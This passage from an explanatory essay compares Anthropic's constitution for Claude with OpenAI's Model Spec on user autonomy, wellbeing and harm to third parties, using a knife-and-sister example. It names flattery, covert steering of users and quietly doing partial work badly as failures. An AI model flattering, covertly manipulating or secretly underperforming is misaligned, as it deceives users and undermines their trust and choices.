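### Developers' rules

Companies that train language models have to turn these distinctions into instructions. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to consider what a person wants immediately, the deeper goal behind the request, and the person's long-term wellbeing. Claude should also respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, so Claude need not teach someone who asks for code how to write it, unless they have said they want to learn. Anthropic counts flattery, encouraging isolation, moralising and paternalism as failures. If a legal activity endangers only the person who wants to do it, Claude should generally favour that person's autonomy.

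Claude should handle requests to hurt someone else differently. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks how to whittle a knife, and Claude should explain. If the user adds that the knife is for killing his sister, Claude should refuse, may address the threat, and can stay wary even if he then says he was joking. Claude should refuse because of the danger to the sister, whether the wish is a passing impulse or a settled one. When Claude helps with only part of a task, it should say so instead of quietly doing the work badly, so it shouldn't pretend to comply for the user's own good.

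OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, puts more emphasis on users' freedom within limits on harm. OpenAI wants its models to follow the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, which is enough to handle the case of Fred and his diamond. The models should not flatter users or steer them towards the model's own agenda. A model that follows these rules could tell the insulted man that his plan is cruel and that it won't help, but it shouldn't covertly try to make him more forgiving.

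Both companies apply moral standards that their users didn't choose, but they publish those standards, so people can dispute them directly. Neither document gives a precise way to weigh a person's long-term interests against what he is asking for now. If the man asked for help writing a furious but lawful letter to the stranger, a model would have to judge whether to draft it, suggest waiting until morning, or do both, which would leave the decision with him.
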